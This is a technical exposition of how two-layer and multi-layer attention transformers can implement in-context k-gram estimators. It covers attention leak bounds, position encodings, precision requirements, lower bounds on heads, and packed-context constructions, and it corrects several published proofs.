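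Two coordinates are enough for matching if β can be enormous. If each token m is placed at an angle of 2πm/S on the unit circle, the dot product of two tokens is largest when they are equal. However, the dot product of neighbouring tokens is only about $2\pi^2/S^2$ smaller. For S = 50,000, a gap of 11.5 in the scores would need a β of about 1.5 billion.

Slot 3 is much harder to compress because it holds a whole distribution. A distribution over S tokens has S − 1 free numbers, so a linear readout can't recover all of them from fewer than S − 1 coordinates. Suppose slot 3 has 2,200 coordinates and contains the embedding of one successor with probability 1. The readout assigns 1 to that token and a random value of about 0.02 in size to each of the other 49,999. After a ReLU, the positive random values add up to about 425. Subtracting a threshold of 0.1 before the ReLU would remove nearly all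 of this noise, but also every successor whose true probability is below 0.1. Compression therefore works well when the answer is a single token, but not when the model must report the in-context estimator over a large vocabulary.

### How large β has to be

Return to one-hot slots, and suppose exactly one of T positions matches. It has a score of β and the rest have zero, so the attention that leaks to the wrong positions is

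$$\frac{T-1}{e^\beta + T - 1} \;<\; (T-1)\,e^{-\beta}.$$

To keep the leak below ε, it is enough that

$$\beta \;\ge\; \ln\frac{T-1}{\varepsilon}.$$

For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 11.5. Each tenfold increase in length or tenfold reduction in the leak adds 2.3. The output is a mixture of the estimator, with weight 1 − ε, and the average of the other tokens, with weight ε, so no predicted probability differs from the estimator's by more than ε. The mixing can also improve predictions by smoothing the estimate.

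An implementation's weights must produce this β. Many transformers, including the one Edelman and colleagues define, divide each score by the square root of a dimension. With a head dimension of 128, the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ then needs entries of about 130 to produce a β of 11.5. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ contribute equally, each has entries of about 11.

β needs to grow like log T in the worst case, when the current token has appeared only once before. With $N_u$ matches, the leak is below $\frac{T-N_u}{N_u}e^{-\beta}$. If the current token makes up a fixed fraction f of the sequence, this is about $\frac{1-f}{f}e^{-\beta}$, which doesn't depend on T, so length is a problem for the matching head only when the token is rare. In a chain with three equally common tokens, for example, β = 5.3 keeps the leak at 1% for any T.

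### How errors in layer 1 weaken the match

The previous-token head always has one correct position, however long the sequence is, so it always faces the worst case. At position i, its leak is

$$\delta_i = \frac{i-1}{e^\lambda+i-1},$$

and a leak of at most 1% at position 1,000 again takes a λ of about 11.5.

This leak is more harmful than one in layer 2 because it enters the second head's exponent. Slot 2 now holds the previous token with weight $1-\delta_i$, plus a small mixture of other tokens. If the current token is rare in that mixture, the score at a match falls from β to about $\beta(1-\delta_i)$. With a single match among 1,000 positions and β = 11.5, a layer-1 leak of 1% raises the layer-2 leak from 1% to 1.1%, a leak of 10% raises it to 3%, and a leak of 50% raises it to 76%.

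A finite λ gives earlier matches more weight than later ones, because the leak grows with position. With λ = β = 11.5, a match near the start of 1,000 tokens gets about 12% more weight than one near the end. Limiting this difference to 1% requires $\beta T e^{-\lambda}$ to be at most 0.01. With β still at 11.5, λ must then be about 14, so the first layer needs slightly larger scores than the second. In the construction by Rajaraman and colleagues, where λ and β both equal κ², the same condition gives κ² ≈ 14.2.

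An MLP between the layers can remove the error in slot 2 by rounding. The correct entries of slot 2 are all 0 or 1, and Yang and colleagues show how a small ReLU network can round a value below 1/4 to 0 and a value above 3/4 to 1. The leak then only has to stay below 1/4, and a λ of 8 is enough for 1,000 positions. Rounding doesn't work for slot 3, because its correct entries can be any fraction.

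### Why fixed weights fail on longer sequences

A trained network's weights stay fixed when the sequence gets longer, but each new position adds a term to the softmax denominator. For example, λ = β = 11.5 suits 1,000 tokens, but at 100,000 tokens the previous-token head puts only half its weight on the correct position near the end of the sequence. A single late match would receive half the attention in layer 2 if the first layer were perfect, but the actual first layer reduces the match's score to about 5.7, so it receives only 0.3%.

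One of two ways to fix this is to let the scores grow with length. Yang and colleagues allow position features to depend on the input length T, and a feature that multiplies the query by ln T would give a match a score of c ln T. The leak is then below $T^{1-c}$, so setting c = 2 keeps it below 1/T at every length.

The other change, which works only for the previous-token head, is to penalise positions more the further away they are. Wang and colleagues use ALiBi, which lowers the score by a constant p for every step of distance. Position i − 1 has a score of zero, i − 2 has −p, i − 3 has −2p, and so on. The terms in the softmax form a geometric series, so the leak is at most $e^{-p}$ at every sequence length, or about 1% for p = 4.6. Their theorem bounds the error by a constant times $e^{-p}$, also at every length. The theorem relies on a strict causal mask, since without one each position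 would attend most to itself.

Wang and colleagues define their target as a softmax over matches with finite scores, so any leakage in the second layer is part of the target and doesn't count as error. The theorem therefore doesn't make the whole estimator independent of length.

### Position encodings for the previous-token head

A network with no position encoding can't form this head in its first layer. In a sequence that repeats one token, every key is the same, so every position receives equal attention. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves the impossibility with a counterexample of this kind.

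The one-hot positions of Nichani and colleagues require T coordinates and an attention matrix with T² possible entries, and they include no vector for a position beyond the maximum length. Nearly orthogonal position vectors reduce the width to the order of log T, but this saves coordinates only for long sequences. With a tolerance of 1/4, Yang and colleagues' formula gives about 1,500 coordinates for 1,000 positions and 2,300 for 100,000.

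They also describe an encoding with just two position coordinates, j and j². The query and key matrices can combine these into the score

$$2(i-1)j - j^2 = (i-1)^2 - \big(j-(i-1)\big)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every j, so it cancels in the softmax. The second is zero at j = i − 1 and decreases with the square of the distance from that position. When the score is multiplied by λ, only about $2e^{-\lambda}$ of the attention weight falls on other positions, mostly the two neighbours of i − 1, whatever the sequence length. However, the coordinates reach T², which is a million for T = 1,000, and the score depends on small differences between these large numbers.

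Sinusoidal encodings keep the numbers between −1 and 1. They represent position i by pairs (cos iθ, sin iθ) with a different frequency θ for each pair. Moving back one position rotates each pair by a fixed angle, so the score matrix can consist of rotations that turn the encoding of i into that of i − 1. Position j then scores

$$\sum_f \cos\big((i-1-j)\,\theta_f\big),$$

which is largest at j = i − 1, where every cosine is 1.

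Rotary encoding, which many current language models use, produces the same sum without storing positions in the stream. It splits the query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair f at position i by the angle $i\theta_f$, where $\theta_f = b^{-2f/d}$, d is the head dimension and b is typically 10,000 (*AdaRoPE*, 2026). The dot product then depends on position only through the distance i − j. In a previous-token head, every query and key can be the same constant vector, except for one extra rotation that moves the peak from distance 0 to distance 1. *Round and Round We Go!* uses this construction to prove that a rotary head can put more than 1 − ε of its attention on the previous token, for any ε and any fixed maximum length.

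This works well only with several frequencies. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns, so that pair alone can hardly distinguish i − 1 from i − 45. The slowest pairs barely turn from one token to the next. With 64 pairs and b = 10,000, the sum at the correct position exceeds the sum at its two neighbours by 1.9, and the sums at distant positions are much lower still. Multiplying each pair's contribution by 2.8 reduces the leak to about 1%, and at practical lengths more distant tokens hardly change it. The proof needs a maximum length because, over a long enough distance, all the rotations come close to lining up again.

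The table compares the costs for a leak of 1% at 1,000 positions, with 64 pairs for the last two encodings.

| Encoding | Extra coordinates in the stream | Multiplier on the score | As T grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative bias at distance 1 only | 0 | 11.5 | multiplier grows with ln T |
| Linear distance bias, strict mask | 0 | 4.6 | no change |
| One-hot positions | 1,000 | 11.5 | width also grows with T |
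| j and j² | 2 | 5.3 | coordinates grow with T² |
| Sinusoidal | 128 | 2.8 | almost no change |
| Rotary | 0 | 2.8 | almost no change |

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* also finds such a head in the first layer of Google's language model Gemma 7B. The head relies mainly on the highest frequencies, which change the attention score most from one position to the next.

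However, rotary encoding is a poor fit for the matching head, because that head's scores shouldn't depend on distance. Even the slowest of the 64 pairs turns by 1.2 radians over 10,000 tokens. If the head compared tokens through that pair alone, with β = 11.5, a match 10,000 tokens back would get about a thousandth of the weight of a recent one. The same paper proves that a head with a single rotary frequency can't attend reliably to a chosen token once the sequence is long enough.

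Leaving some coordinates unrotated solves this, because the matching head can use the unrotated coordinates and the previous-token head can use the rotated ones. In the paper's experiments with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, removing the slowest quarter of the rotations lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia text, but made a negligible difference on a second dataset. The rotary proof covers only the previous-token head, and Wang and colleagues leave extending their two-layer theorem to rotary encodings for future work.

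### How many bits the circuit needs

Rajaraman and colleagues state without proof that O(log T) bits of precision are enough to bring the construction within O(1/T) of the estimator. The calculations above suggest why. Limiting the leak in layer 2 to 1/T requires a β of about 2 ln T, and keeping the matches equal to the same accuracy requires a λ of about 2 ln T + ln β. For T = 1,000, β is about 13.8 and λ is about 16.4, so the weights stay small.

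The attention weights need most of the bits, since they can be as small as 1/T in a context of T tokens. If the network rounds each of T weights to p binary places, the errors add up to at most about $T \cdot 2^{-p}$. Setting p = 2 log₂ T, or about 20 bits for 1,000 tokens, reduces this bound to about 1/T. Packing several earlier tokens into one vector takes additional bits for each token.

A rounding error of 1/T is negligible compared with the uncertainty of the estimate. If a token's true probability is 1/2, a count-based estimate from 333 observations has a standard error of 0.027, while the rounding error is 0.001.

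Coarse rounding can remove the leak. Yang and colleagues point out that softmax becomes exactly hard attention if the exponentials of the non-matching scores, taken relative to the top score, round to zero. In standard 16-bit floating point, the smallest positive number is $2^{-24}$, so this happens once β exceeds about 17.3. Computing the exponentials in 32 bits raises this threshold to about 104.

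### The cost of using one layer

A single layer needs far more resources for the same task. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) study the task of returning the most recent successor of each token in a sequence of n tokens over three symbols. They prove that in a one-layer network, the number of heads times the width times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to n. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, constant width and O(log n) bits. The proof encodes a string of bits in the sequence, and the position of a marker token determines which bit is the answer. A single layer has to compress the bits into a few weighted sums before the marker's position can affect them, so those sums must encode the whole string. Rajaraman and colleagues use a similar argument for the order-2 estimator, which their theorem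 calls the conditional 3-gram. To compute it to within 1/(3T) on sequences of T tokens over three symbols, a one-layer network with H heads, width d and p bits of precision must satisfy 2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3. With 32 heads and 16 bits, a sequence of 100,000 tokens requires a width of at least 2,020.

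## Longer contexts with one attention head for each earlier token

For order k, the matching head has to check the k tokens before each candidate position. The direct extension of the basic circuit uses k heads in layer 1, one for each of these tokens, and keeps a single matching head in layer 2. Rajaraman and colleagues give this construction in Theorem 4.4.

The residual stream now has k + 2 slots. Slot 1 holds the current token, slots 2 to k + 1 receive the tokens at distances 1 to k, and the last slot receives the prediction. Head h of layer 1 has a position bias of λ at distance h and zero at every other distance, and it copies slot 1 of the attended position into slot h + 1. As λ grows, the stream at every position after the k-th approaches

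$$x_i = (e_{t_i},\ e_{t_{i-1}},\ \dots,\ e_{t_{i-k}},\ 0).$$

### The shifted comparison

At the last position T, the k most recent tokens sit in slots 1 to k. At an earlier position j, the k tokens before j sit in slots 2 to k + 1. The matching head therefore has to compare slot h of the query with slot h + 1 of the key. For k = 2, its score matrix is

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \beta \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

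For general k, there are k identity blocks, all one step to the right of the main diagonal. Each contributes β if its two tokens agree, so the score counts agreements:

$$s_{Tj} = \beta \sum_{h=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[t_{j-h} = t_{T-h+1}].$$

The sequence A B C B B A B A A B ends in A B, so for k = 2 the query matches B in slot 2 and A in slot 3.

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
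| Slot 1 (current token) | C | B | B | A | B | A | A | B |
| Slot 2 (one back) | B | C | B | B | A | B | A | A |
| Slot 3 (two back) | A | B | C | B | B | A | B | A |
| Score from position 10 | 2β | 0 | β | β | 0 | 2β | 0 | β |

Only positions 3 and 8 score 2β. They hold C and A, so the order-2 estimate is 1/2 for each. The order-1 estimator also counts the tokens after the B's at positions 4 and 5, so it returns 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/4 for C.

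The proof for general k is short. Let u be the last k tokens, and suppose $N_u \ge 1$ positions come directly after an earlier copy of u. Each of these scores kβ. Every other position disagrees in at least one slot and scores at most (k−1)β. (The first k positions need separate treatment, given below.) Dividing all the exponentials in the softmax by $e^{k\beta}$ leaves 1 for each match and at most $e^{-\beta}$ for anything else, so the weight on a match satisfies

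$$\frac{1}{N_u + (T-N_u)e^{-\beta}} \;\le\; a_{Tj} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N_u}.$$

As β goes to infinity, the weight tends to $1/N_u$ and the last slot becomes $N_u(m)/N_u$, the in-context k-gram estimator.

### What order k costs

Rajaraman and colleagues use a width of (k+2)S + k + 1. The k + 1 extra coordinates hold a constant and one flag per head. A position vector sets flag h in the key at distance h, and head h reads only that flag. With the scalar bias, a width of (k+2)S is enough. For three tokens and k = 4, that is 18 coordinates instead of 23. The layer-2 matrices printed in their proof have one row too many. The extra row multiplies the query's constant by the last coordinate of the key's current token, which would wrongly add β to the score of every position holding token S. Removing that row gives the score they state.

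The matching strength β doesn't have to grow with k. Each mismatch lowers a position's score by β for any k, and a softmax depends only on score differences, so the bound on the leak is the same as for order 1 even though scores can reach kβ. With a single match among 1,000 positions, a β of 11.5 still limits the leak to 1%.

Short of that worst case, longer contexts need a slightly larger β. In a long sequence of independent, equally common tokens, there are about k(S−1) positions that miss by one token for each full match, so the leak is about $k(S-1)e^{-\beta}$. With S = 3, a 1% leak requires β to be about 5.3 for k = 1 and 6.7 for k = 4. D'Angelo and colleagues show that the weight on these near misses can smooth the estimate.

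Layer 1's attention also has to be slightly sharper for longer contexts. Its leak lowers a match's score once per slot, so the scores of early and late matches can differ by up to about $k\beta T e^{-\lambda}$. With β = 11.5 and 1,000 tokens, keeping this difference below 0.01 requires a λ of 15.3 at k = 4, compared with 14 at k = 1.

A large vocabulary makes the head dimension a tighter constraint. The score matrix has rank kS, and a head of dimension 128 that compares four tokens has only 32 dimensions for each. Among 50,000 random 32-dimensional sign vectors, a given token's nearest neighbor typically has a dot product of about 0.7 with it. A mismatch may then lower the score by only 0.3β, half as much as when one token has all 128 dimensions, so β has to double to restore the same gap.

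Wang and colleagues build the layer-1 heads from a penalty that grows linearly with distance. Such a head always gives the most weight to the nearest token, so isolating the token two steps back requires subtracting one head's output from another's. If one head puts 99% of its weight on distance 1 and 0.99% on distance 2, a head with a much steeper penalty can cancel the distance-1 part. Multiplying the remainder by about 100 then recovers the token at distance 2 with about 1% leakage from other tokens, but it also enlarges any rounding error. Their theorem covers every sequence length with a width of (k+1)d for d-dimensional tokens. With H heads, the error is at most $(C/H)^q$ for any whole number q, where C grows in proportion to (k+1)q², so the number of heads still has to grow with k.

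### The first k positions, and contexts that never occurred

Near the start of a sequence, some heads have no token at their distance. At position i, every head with h > i − 1 has only zero scores, so it averages the first i tokens. This can produce a false match only if those i tokens are all the same token a and the last k tokens are also all a. The estimate then includes false transitions from a run of a's to another a, one for each a in the opening run, up to k. At k = 1, this is the error at position 1 of the basic circuit. For larger k, the error is rarer but can be larger.

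An all-zero start token removes it for every k. Head i at position i then copies the zeros, so position i loses at least one agreement and scores at most (k−1)β.

Contexts without an earlier copy matter more because they are common. With five equally likely tokens, k = 4 and a sequence of 64 tokens, the last four tokens have no earlier match about nine times in ten. In the hard-attention limit, the head then averages over the positions with the most agreements. All agreements count equally, so at order 2 a position that shares only the older token gets as much weight as one that shares only the latest. A slightly larger β for recent slots would break such ties in favour of the position that shares the more recent token.

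For chains with independent rows, partial matches carry no information, and the start token can again supply the uniform distribution instead. This works if the start token's slot 1 is uniform and the constants in its other slots give it a score between (k−1+1/S)β and kβ, above every partial match and below every full one. The gap on each side is then smaller, at most β/2, so β must at least double.

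### Parents in a causal graph

The k heads in layer 1 can attend to earlier tokens other than the last k. In the more general task of Nichani and colleagues, every position has either no parents or k parents, which can be any earlier positions. As with one parent, each position's parents are the same in every sequence. In one of their examples, position i depends on position i − 1 and on the position about halfway back to the start.

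In their Construction 2, head ℓ finds and copies the ℓ-th parent in the same way that the single head does in Construction 1. When they trained networks with k heads, the heads also learned to copy one parent each.

A fixed shift can't align the query with the keys here, because the parents of position T + 1 need not be a regular step away from those of T. Nichani and colleagues instead have the layer 1 heads, at position T only, copy the parents of T + 1, the token to be predicted. Slot ℓ of the query then corresponds to slot ℓ of every key, and the second attention matrix has one identity block per head on its main diagonal.

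This has two drawbacks. The network predicts only at position T, since at every other position the slots hold that position's own parents. And position T matches itself perfectly, so the output is

$$\frac{N_u(m)+\mathbb{1}[m=t_T]}{N_u+1},$$

where u now stands for the values of the k parents. Nichani and colleagues drop the extra count as negligible in long sequences. It isn't negligible when a context has occurred only once before, because half of the probability then goes to the last token. An entry of $-\beta_2$ for the pair (T, T), in the block of the second matrix that compares positions, would remove it.

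Storing arbitrary parents takes many parameters. *What One Cannot, Two Can* gives a count of about 30 million for the construction with k = 4, three tokens and 1,000 positions, though nearly all are zero.

### Using depth instead of heads

Extra layers can replace extra heads because a head can copy all the tokens already collected at the position it attends to. Suppose each layer has one head. The first head copies the token one position back, so every position holds two tokens. The second attends two positions back and copies both tokens stored there, for a total of four. The third attends four positions back, for a total of eight. Each layer doubles the window, so collecting the current token and its $k$ predecessors takes $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ layers.

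Rajaraman and colleagues implement the doubling with heads that attend equally to the current position and the more distant one, so the first layer writes the sum $e_{t_i} + e_{t_{i-1}}$. The residual stream also holds $e_{t_i}$ separately, so a linear map can subtract it from the sum. The matching head's matrices include all such subtractions.

Their Theorem 4.5 gives $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ as the total number of layers, but leaves out the layer that does the matching. At k = 1 the formula gives one layer, although the basic circuit needs two. At k = 6 it gives three, which their lower bound excludes. The proof works with one more layer, so the correct total is $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$.

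Adding layers reduces the number of heads but not the width, because every position still has to store k + 1 tokens. The theorem allows up to 2k(S+1) + S coordinates. For k = 8 and a vocabulary of three tokens, the embedding in the proof has 56 coordinates, compared with 39 for the k-head version, because it rounds the nine slots it needs up to sixteen. Copying only the needed slots in the last collecting layer would bring the width back to (k+2)S. Errors also accumulate across layers. A token 15 steps back passes through four heads, so a 1% leak in each adds up to almost 4%.

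The two designs are ends of a range. If every position already holds w tokens, a layer with H heads can copy blocks from w, 2w, …, Hw steps back and enlarge the window to w(H+1). For k = 8, the window has to hold nine tokens, which takes one collecting layer with eight heads, two layers with two heads each, or four layers with one head each. With the matching layer and its single head included, the two-layer design uses nine heads, and the three-layer and five-layer designs use five each.

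### How few heads are enough

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a limit, under one condition: in every layer before the last, attention depends only on positions and not on tokens. All the attention-only constructions above satisfy it in the hard-attention limit. Let $H_\ell$ be the number of heads in layer ℓ of an attention-only transformer with L layers. No head in layer L can then be an order-k induction head if

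$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} (H_\ell + 1) \le k-2.$$

This rules out two-layer transformers with k − 3 or fewer heads in layer 1. It also rules out transformers with one head per layer if they have two layers and k ≥ 4, or three layers and k ≥ 6.

This is because the condition makes the residual stream linear in the tokens. Suppose the sequences use only two tokens, coded as +1 and −1. Let the vector x hold the last k tokens and y the k tokens before some much earlier position, with everything else fixed. The score of that position has the form $x^\top(My+m)$ plus terms that don't depend on x, where the weights determine the matrix M and the vector m. For the score to be highest exactly when x = y, each entry of My + m must have the same sign as the corresponding entry of y, for all $2^k$ choices of y. Rajaraman and colleagues show that this is impossible if M has rank k − 2 or less, and that M's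 rank can't exceed the product above.

Their theorem leaves open whether k − 2 or k − 1 heads could be enough in a two-layer network. A shorter argument settles it. The sign condition for entry h is

$$M_{hh} + y_h m_h + \sum_{l\ne h} y_h y_l M_{hl} > 0 \quad\text{for every } y,$$

and the least favourable choice of signs turns this into $M_{hh} > |m_h| + \sum_{l \ne h}|M_{hl}|$. A matrix whose diagonal entries outweigh the rest of their rows in this way is invertible, so M must have the full rank k.

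The product also overstates the rank by one. It counts the routes by which a token can reach the last layer, each using at most one head per layer. The route that uses no heads carries only a position's own token, which is not part of y, so the product must be at least k + 1. The block-copying designs have a product of exactly k + 1. Under the condition, a two-layer network needs k heads, and a network with one head per layer needs $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$ layers.

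Rajaraman and colleagues base the condition on experiments. In a two-layer, one-head attention-only model trained on order-1 chains, they found that the first layer's attention hardly varied across 100 sequences. For k = 2 and 3, some heads did vary with the input, which they attribute to unfinished training. They expect the bounds to hold approximately when the variation is small, but they don't prove this.

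Even where the bound applies, it limits only one way of computing the estimate. A network could use tokens to direct attention in an early layer, as the duplicate-token head of the Q-composition circuit does. It could also combine several last-layer heads, none of which singles out the full matches, because heads with different finite scores return different weighted averages of the same successors. Rajaraman and colleagues say that an order-k induction head isn't strictly necessary for the estimate, but whether another attention-only circuit can produce it with fewer heads remains open. MLPs and layer normalisation offer another way around the bound, because they make the residual stream nonlinear in the tokens.

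### The whole transition table at once

All these circuits return one row of the transition table, the row for the context that ends the sequence. A model may need the other rows too. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, train transformers on a mixture of order-1 and higher-order chains, where the best prediction depends on which order produced the sequence. To judge an order s, the Bayesian predictor compares how well each order fits the whole sequence, using approximately

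$$\log p(X \mid s) \approx \sum_t \log \hat p(t_t \mid t_{t-1},\dots,t_{t-s}) - \frac{S^s(S-1)}{2}\log T.$$

The sum covers every transition in the sequence X, so it involves every row the sequence has used. The second term penalises larger tables. With three tokens and T = 300, order 3 must improve the log-likelihood by about 137 to become the better explanation.

Deora and colleagues prove that a two-layer attention-only transformer can output the entire order-1 table with one head in layer 1 and S heads in layer 2 (they write V for the vocabulary size). Layer 1 is the usual previous-token head. Each layer-2 head is responsible for one token v and ignores the current token. Its query is constant, and its key reads the coordinate for v from the slot of the previous token. With the slots used here, the only nonzero block of its score matrix is

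$$\beta\,\mathbf{1}\,e_v^\top,$$

which gives a score of β wherever the previous token was v. In the hard-attention limit, the head averages the successors of v and returns row v. The matrix has rank 1, whereas a head that has to match any current token needs rank S.

The stated width of 3S applies to each head's output vector. Because the table has S² entries, the construction keeps the S outputs separate and joins them into a vector of 3S² numbers before the final projection. With S = 50, this vector has 7,500 numbers, compared with 150 for each head's output. The fault at position 1 here adds a false repetition of the first token to that token's row in every sequence, not only in those that end with their first token, unless a start token prevents it.

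For order s, Deora and colleagues extend the idea to $S^s$ heads in layer 2, one per context, so three tokens and order 3 require 27 heads. The table alone doesn't give the likelihood, because the sum weights each logarithm by a count, and averages over matches don't contain the counts. The two-layer models that Deora and colleagues trained inferred the order of the chain with a single head in layer 2, so a network doesn't need to lay out the full table in this way to choose between orders.

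## Any order with one head per layer

Layer normalisation gets around the previous section's bound and lets one head replace k heads. In July 2024, Rajaraman and colleagues built an order-k circuit with three layers and one head per layer, after their single-head models had learned higher orders than any known construction could explain. In August 2025, *What One Cannot, Two Can* reduced the three layers to two. Both constructions store the last k tokens in a single slot of S coordinates, for any k.

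### Packing the context into one vector

A *packed context* is a sum of the one-hot vectors of the last k tokens, with weights that triple at each step into the past. For the k tokens before position i, it is

$$\mathbf v_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{h=1}^{k} 3^{h-1} e_{t_{i-h}}, \qquad Z = 1+3+\dots+3^{k-1} = \frac{3^k-1}{2}.$$

Dividing by Z makes the entries add up to 1. For k = 4, the weights from the newest token to the oldest are 1/40, 3/40, 9/40 and 27/40.

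This vector determines the whole context, including the order of the tokens. Suppose its entries are 28/40 for A and 12/40 for B. The only way to write 28 as a sum of different powers of 3 is 27 + 1, so A appears four steps back and one step back. Likewise, 12 is 9 + 3, so B appears three and two steps back, and the context is A B B A.

A single attention head can compute $\mathbf v_i$, because a softmax already outputs a weighted average. Its position bias is $\lambda + h\ln 3$ at each distance h in the window from 1 to k, and zero elsewhere. As λ grows, the weights outside the window go to zero, while those inside keep the ratios 1 : 3 : 9 and so on, because λ is added to the graded term $h\ln 3$. The printed proof of Rajaraman and colleagues instead multiplies the graded scores by a constant and sends it to infinity, which would put all the attention on the oldest token in the window.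 *What One Cannot, Two Can* corrects this by adding the constant.

The matching head also needs a packed version of the k tokens that end the sequence, including the current one:

$$\mathbf u_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} 3^{h} e_{t_{i-h}}.$$

An earlier position j follows a copy of the final context exactly when $\mathbf v_j = \mathbf u_T$.

### Why the dot product prefers the wrong context

Attention scores are dot products, which depend on the lengths of the vectors as well as how closely they match. With one slot per token, every key vector has the same length, so the best match has the largest dot product. Packed context vectors differ in length. The vector for a context that repeats one token has length 1, while the vector for a mixed context is shorter because its weight is spread over several coordinates.

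Take k = 2 and a sequence that ends in A B. The table compares the four possible contexts, with the older token first.

| Context | Packed vector (A, B) | Dot product with A B | Length | Cosine with A B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A | (1, 0) | 0.750 | 1 | 0.949 |
| A B | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.625 | 0.791 | 1 |
| B A | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.375 | 0.791 | 0.600 |
| B B | (0, 1) | 0.250 | 1 | 0.316 |

The dot product is largest for A A. If A A has occurred, a head that uses these scores copies the tokens that followed it, and larger weights only concentrate the head's attention more on those tokens.

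Dividing the dot product of two vectors by their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and smaller otherwise. Two packed contexts that point in the same direction are equal, because the entries of each add up to 1. The cosine is therefore largest exactly at the full matches. If the score is κ times the cosine, the hard-attention limit κ → ∞ gives the in-context k-gram estimator.

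Only the keys need normalising. The query's length is the same for every candidate position, so it can't change how the positions rank by score. That length is always between 0.7 and 1, so leaving the query unnormalised reduces the scores by at most 30%.

### Getting the length from layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, then divides by their standard deviation. The division can normalise the vector's length, but subtracting the mean can remove the information that distinguishes one packed vector from another. Applied directly to the packed vectors in the table, layer normalisation turns both (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.25) into (1, −1), so A A and A B become identical.

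Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this by normalising the vector $[\mathbf x;\, -\mathbf x]$, which places a negative copy of $\mathbf x$ after the original. The mean is then zero. If $\mathbf x$ has d entries, the variance of the 2d entries is $\|\mathbf x\|^2/d$, and the first half of the output is

$$\sqrt d\;\frac{\mathbf x}{\|\mathbf x\|}.$$

The next weight matrix can absorb the factor √d.

The stated width leaves out the space this trick needs. Rajaraman and colleagues double the whole residual stream to hold the negative copies. *What One Cannot, Two Can* adopts the trick but gives the width as 6S + 3, treating the doubling as implicit. Counting the doubling, the width would be 12S + 6. However, one extra slot of S coordinates is enough, because nothing reads the negative copies and they can all share it. The width is then 7S + 3.

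The MLP also needs a linear map between its ReLU and the normalisation, since a ReLU can't output the negative copy. The architecture of Rajaraman and colleagues includes this map. The formulas in the later paper apply the normalisation directly to the ReLU's output, so they work only with that paper's redefined normalisation.

Both papers place layer normalisation after the MLP, while the standard transformer they describe has it before. Rajaraman and colleagues state that their theorem also holds for the standard arrangement, but their proof is for the one with normalisation after the MLP.

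### From three layers to two

In the three-layer circuit, layer 1 computes $\mathbf u_i$ and layer 2 computes $\mathbf v_i$ at every position $i$. The MLP after each layer copies out the new vector for normalisation. Layer 3 compares the normalised $\mathbf u_T$ with the normalised $\mathbf v_j$ at every $j$ and averages the tokens at the positions where they match.

The attention in the first two layers depends only on position, as the lower bound in the previous section assumes. The bound still does not apply to this circuit, because the length of $\mathbf v_j$ is not a linear function of the tokens.

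Layer 2 doesn't use anything layer 1 writes, so Theorem 2 of *What One Cannot, Two Can* moves layer 2's head into layer 1, where the two heads work in parallel. The resulting construction has two layers for any k, with two heads in the first and one in the second.

The construction in Theorem 3 omits the head that computes $\mathbf u_i$. The remaining head computes $\mathbf v_i$, which lacks the current token and includes one token older than needed. The residual stream still holds the current token in its own slot, so the MLP only has to identify the oldest token and remove it.

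### Recovering the query from the key

In $\mathbf v_i$, the oldest token has weight $3^{k-1}/Z$, which is always more than 2/3, so the other tokens' weights total less than 1/3. After subtracting 1/2 from every entry, only the oldest token's coordinate is positive. A ReLU sets the other entries to zero, and layer normalisation scales the remaining one to 1, giving the one-hot vector $e_{t_{i-k}}$.

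The paper's construction subtracts the largest combined value the other tokens could reach. This is correct in exact arithmetic but leaves no margin for error on that side. A threshold of 1/2 leaves a margin of at least 1/6 on both sides for every k.

The other steps are linear. Multiplying $\mathbf v_i$ by 3 gives

$$3\mathbf v_i = \frac1Z\left(3e_{t_{i-1}} + 9e_{t_{i-2}} + \dots + 3^k e_{t_{i-k}}\right).$$

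This has every term of $\mathbf u_i$ except the current token, plus one unwanted term for the oldest token. Adding the first and subtracting the second gives

$$\mathbf u_i = \frac{1}{Z}e_{t_i} + 3\mathbf v_i - \frac{3^k}{Z}e_{t_{i-k}}.$$

For k = 2 and a sequence ending in A B A, $\mathbf v_T$ is (0.75, 0.25) and Z is 4. The formula gives (0.25, 0) + (2.25, 0.75) − (2.25, 0) = (0.25, 0.75), which is the packed form of B A.

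The paper prints this formula incorrectly. The proof sketch multiplies $\mathbf v_i$ by the one-hot vector of the oldest token and divides the product by Z, although $\mathbf v_i$ already includes this division. The appendix drops the multiplication but keeps the extra division in the formula and the weight matrix. The next line of its derivation is correct only without the extra division. In the example, the extra division gives (−1.44, 0.19), which becomes (0, 1) after the ReLU and normalisation, so the head would search for B B instead of B A. With a coefficient of 3, the construction works as claimed.

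"Two-layer" counts only attention layers. The construction stacks three MLP layers between them: one isolates the oldest token, one forms and normalises $\mathbf u_i$, and one normalises $\mathbf v_i$. A variant with two MLP layers normalises the queries and keys inside the second attention layer. A standard transformer has one MLP after each attention layer, and one would be enough in this variant. For each token m, two ReLU units can compute

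$$\mathrm{ReLU}(3v_m-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(3v_m-2),$$

which is 1 for the oldest token and 0 for every other. The query matrix can then combine this result with the current token and $\mathbf v_i$, since the formula for $\mathbf u_i$ is linear in all three.

### False matches at the start of a sequence

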